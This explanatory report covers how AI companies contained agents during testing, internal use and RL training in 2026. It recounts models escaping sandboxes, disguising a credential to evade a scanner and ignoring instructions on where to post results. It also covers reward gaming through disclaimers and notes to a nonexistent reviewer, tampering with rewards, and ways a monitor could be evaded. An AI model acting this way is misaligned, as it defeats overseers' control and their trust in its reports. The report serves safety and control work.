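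Older models are also not reliably safer. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Mythos 5 attempted attacks on outsiders far more often than the later Mythos 5.1, so a rule that favoured the older model would have kept developers on the more dangerous of the two.

### Examining a model before staff use it

If a company instead examined each new model for two weeks before staff could use it, the same four-month trend suggests that the longest tasks their model could complete would be about 8 per cent shorter. That is a much smaller loss than they would face by staying six months behind, but the examination may miss important problems.

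OpenAI found this with its long-horizon model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. The company let some staff use the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. After an hour, the model found a flaw in the sandbox's limits on outside access and submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries credit it.

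In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the servers behind an evaluation. A credential scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access after incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a failed attempt to get into other employees'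 machines, which many companies would take more seriously.

OpenAI restored limited access, and by July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. Its examination before internal use had missed the problem, but restricting access to a few closely watched users had allowed OpenAI to find it early.

Anthropic had a similar problem with the models involved in the summer's security incidents. It wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope. Such tests should help with known problems, but one-hour tasks are weak evidence of how a model will behave on its third day of work.

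In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described internal use as a separate stage between sandboxed research and public release, with alignment tests and close monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this stage because staff can connect a model to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Tests can help the company decide when a model may enter the development environment, but it still has to limit what the model can do there.

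### A sandbox for each coding agent

One way to do this is to give every coding agent its own sandbox inside the development environment. For example, if the team of five asked a commercial agent to add a feature to the harness, the agent would get a container with a copy of the code and its tests. The container would hold no passwords and have no network connection, so the agent could not change the team's real code or use the key for the large model. As with Inspect, the program that runs the agent would stay outside the container. When the agent finished, a developer would read its changes and decide whether to add them to the real code.

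Companies that rely heavily on agents do this only partly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes using sandboxes, or automatic classifiers that screen an agent's actions, for the most autonomous internal uses. The company has also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. These measures limit how far an agent could get if it had no sandbox or broke out of one.

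A sandboxed agent can't do work that depends on live systems, such as the cluster repair. An engineer could sometimes copy a few failing jobs into the sandbox, but a fault that appears only when thousands of jobs run together would not show up there.

Reviewing the agent's code is a larger burden. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, that engineer had more than six times as much Claude-written code to check each day as the total they merged daily in 2024. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude produces code faster than people can read it.

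An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic. When the company tested it on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That is useful for an extra check, but it would have missed most of the bugs, and these were presumably accidental. A flaw that a model had tried to hide would be harder to find, particularly if the reviewer shared that model's blind spots.

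A small team can spend most of its reviewing effort on the code where a flaw would do the most harm. The agent's sandbox protects the laptop, but the agent's code will leave that sandbox and become part of the harness that has to contain the large model. If 400 of the harness's 5,000 lines apply the network settings, run the probe and check the hashes, the developers could write those lines themselves and give the rest an ordinary review. They should also avoid using the large model as their coding agent, since it would then be writing part of its own test.

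### Training as a third environment

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model repeatedly attempts tasks in practice environments, a scorer rewards some attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The model issues commands throughout, so it needs the isolation of a test environment. But whatever happens in the sandbox also changes the weights, which are among the most valuable files a company has. A scoring loophole that would spoil the result of an ordinary test can teach the model to look for loopholes if it occurs during training.

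The model's trust level can therefore become invalid during the run, because the team's approval of its small model covers one exact file and every weight update produces a different one. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward intended to encourage honesty. Anthropic restored weights saved before this behavior began and changed the training environments.

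Anthropic also tested how far such a change could go by training a model on 80 real practice environments in which models had cheated or could have. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a scorer, gave advice on making biological weapons. Before this training, the model misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations, so testing it then could have given false reassurance. Because Anthropic chose the environments for their faults, the experiment is a poor guide to how often such behavior occurs, though it shows that it can.

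Training also involves many more attempts than testing. Suppose the team trained its small model for 200 rounds of 64 attempts, or 12,800 in total, in a sandbox where one attempt in 100,000 led to a compromise. The chance of at least one compromise would be 12 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for 300 test runs. If the rate doubled after every 50 rounds because the model was learning bad habits, the chance would be 38 per cent. If a check of the saved weights after 150 rounds then led the team to stop training, the chance would fall to 20 per cent.

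Monitoring is harder in training, too. A monitor in a test can end a run when it detects an escape attempt. If the model lost its reward in training when the same monitor flagged it, the model could learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Anthropic modified its classifier for this reason before using it in RL.

### The training pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in 2026 to repair these environments. Anthropic first did so in April, before the summer's incidents. Its staff were creating practice environments faster than they could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults, and reinstated each of those only after repairing it.

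In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in RL on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at that point, and the company restarted it on August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported on August 31 that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and that most RL had resumed.

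Another pause at OpenAI followed an incident on September 20. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that a research model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The network boundary failed because a name-lookup service was badly configured, and the model sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case soon afterwards. But the automatic stop didn't work, and someone cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

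OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and restricted name lookups to an approved list. It also stopped training and running its frontier models internally for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack isolated copies of its own systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

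| What the company stopped | For how long | What has resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of the long-horizon model | Ended several weeks before July 20 | Limited access, with monitoring of whole sessions |
| Anthropic: changes to RL environments | About a month from April | Repaired environments, after a new review of each |
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | That training; the largest planned run followed on August 28 |
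| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Most RL by August 31; some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier |
| OpenAI: training and internal running of frontier models | 11 days from September 20 | Both, on October 1, but not the training of the model in the incident |

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the models practise browsing on an "offline world" of stored web pages. Diario TI notes that the environment still has some outside connections so that staff can operate and monitor the training. It is therefore less isolated than a physically disconnected computer, and its safety depends on the model being unable to use those connections.

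The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found several flaws in OpenAI's internal system during a trial review. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

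#### A stop that doesn't depend on the training job

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system to address the failure that let the September run continue for hours. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each research job an identifier at the start. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that identifier. To stop the job, a monitor signals Control Room to withdraw the authorisation, and within 35 seconds the model stops producing output for that job. If Control Room breaks down, every request for model output fails.

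This is a better place for the switch than the research code, which many people write and change. A faulty job can't keep going after the order to stop, because it needs the model's next reply to do anything more. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or monitor flags the job to be stopped. In September, almost 15 minutes could have passed before that, long enough for a model to do a lot of damage.

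### Safety cases before a training run

Pauses come after something has gone wrong, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular way of deploying a system is safe enough. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

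For the team's hypothetical 200 rounds of training, the case might be that the model can't reach anything valuable. The evidence would be the final network settings, a probe before every round and a stop switch tested that morning. The case would also need a point at which it stops applying, for instance after 50 rounds or at the first attempt to contact another machine.

An expiry condition matters more in training than in most other uses of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, but a training run keeps changing the system. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities emerge as models advance.

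By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj. This rule is much wider than the September proposal, which concerned frontier RL runs. With so many jobs, some of the cases may be little more than forms, and approval means less if it comes from people who want the job to run. Outside assessors could provide a check. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run.

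### Friction

Many of these measures slow people down, so staff may find ways around them. A developer who has to wait two weeks for a better coding agent may use a personal account. An engineer who has to send every small repair through a gate will be tempted to make it on the test machine.

OpenAI says that tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used to run the models it covers. It later said that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, though it told TechCrunch that this decision had nothing to do with any security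 incident.

The evidence that friction weakens safeguards is less direct. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about practice environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. It had already found that problems were outpacing its ability to fix them, so overwork may have contributed. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. OpenAI has adjusted its session monitor to interrupt people less often, and says this did not weaken the safeguards. In Rashidi's survey, users of agent frameworks had to choose between unrestricted access and constant approvals. These examples suggest that people tire of safeguards that demand too much attention, though none shows an employee deliberately evading a separation.

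Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose one session in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous session but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. About ten out of every eleven alerts will be false. A reviewer who dismisses every alert will be right about 91 per cent of the time but will miss every dangerous session.

Models can take shortcuts as well. In one low-severity case in OpenAI's replay, the long-horizon model started a second coding session with the usual approval checks switched off, although it could have done the same job with them on.

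Friction is a good reason to choose safeguards that work even when developers are impatient. A hurried developer can't start the large model on a laptop that holds no key for it, and a job that Control Room doesn't recognise gets no output. Making the permitted route quick also helps. The team of five could give developers a single command that opens a fresh sandbox containing the latest code and a coding agent. If this takes ten seconds, few people will bother to run the agent outside the sandbox.
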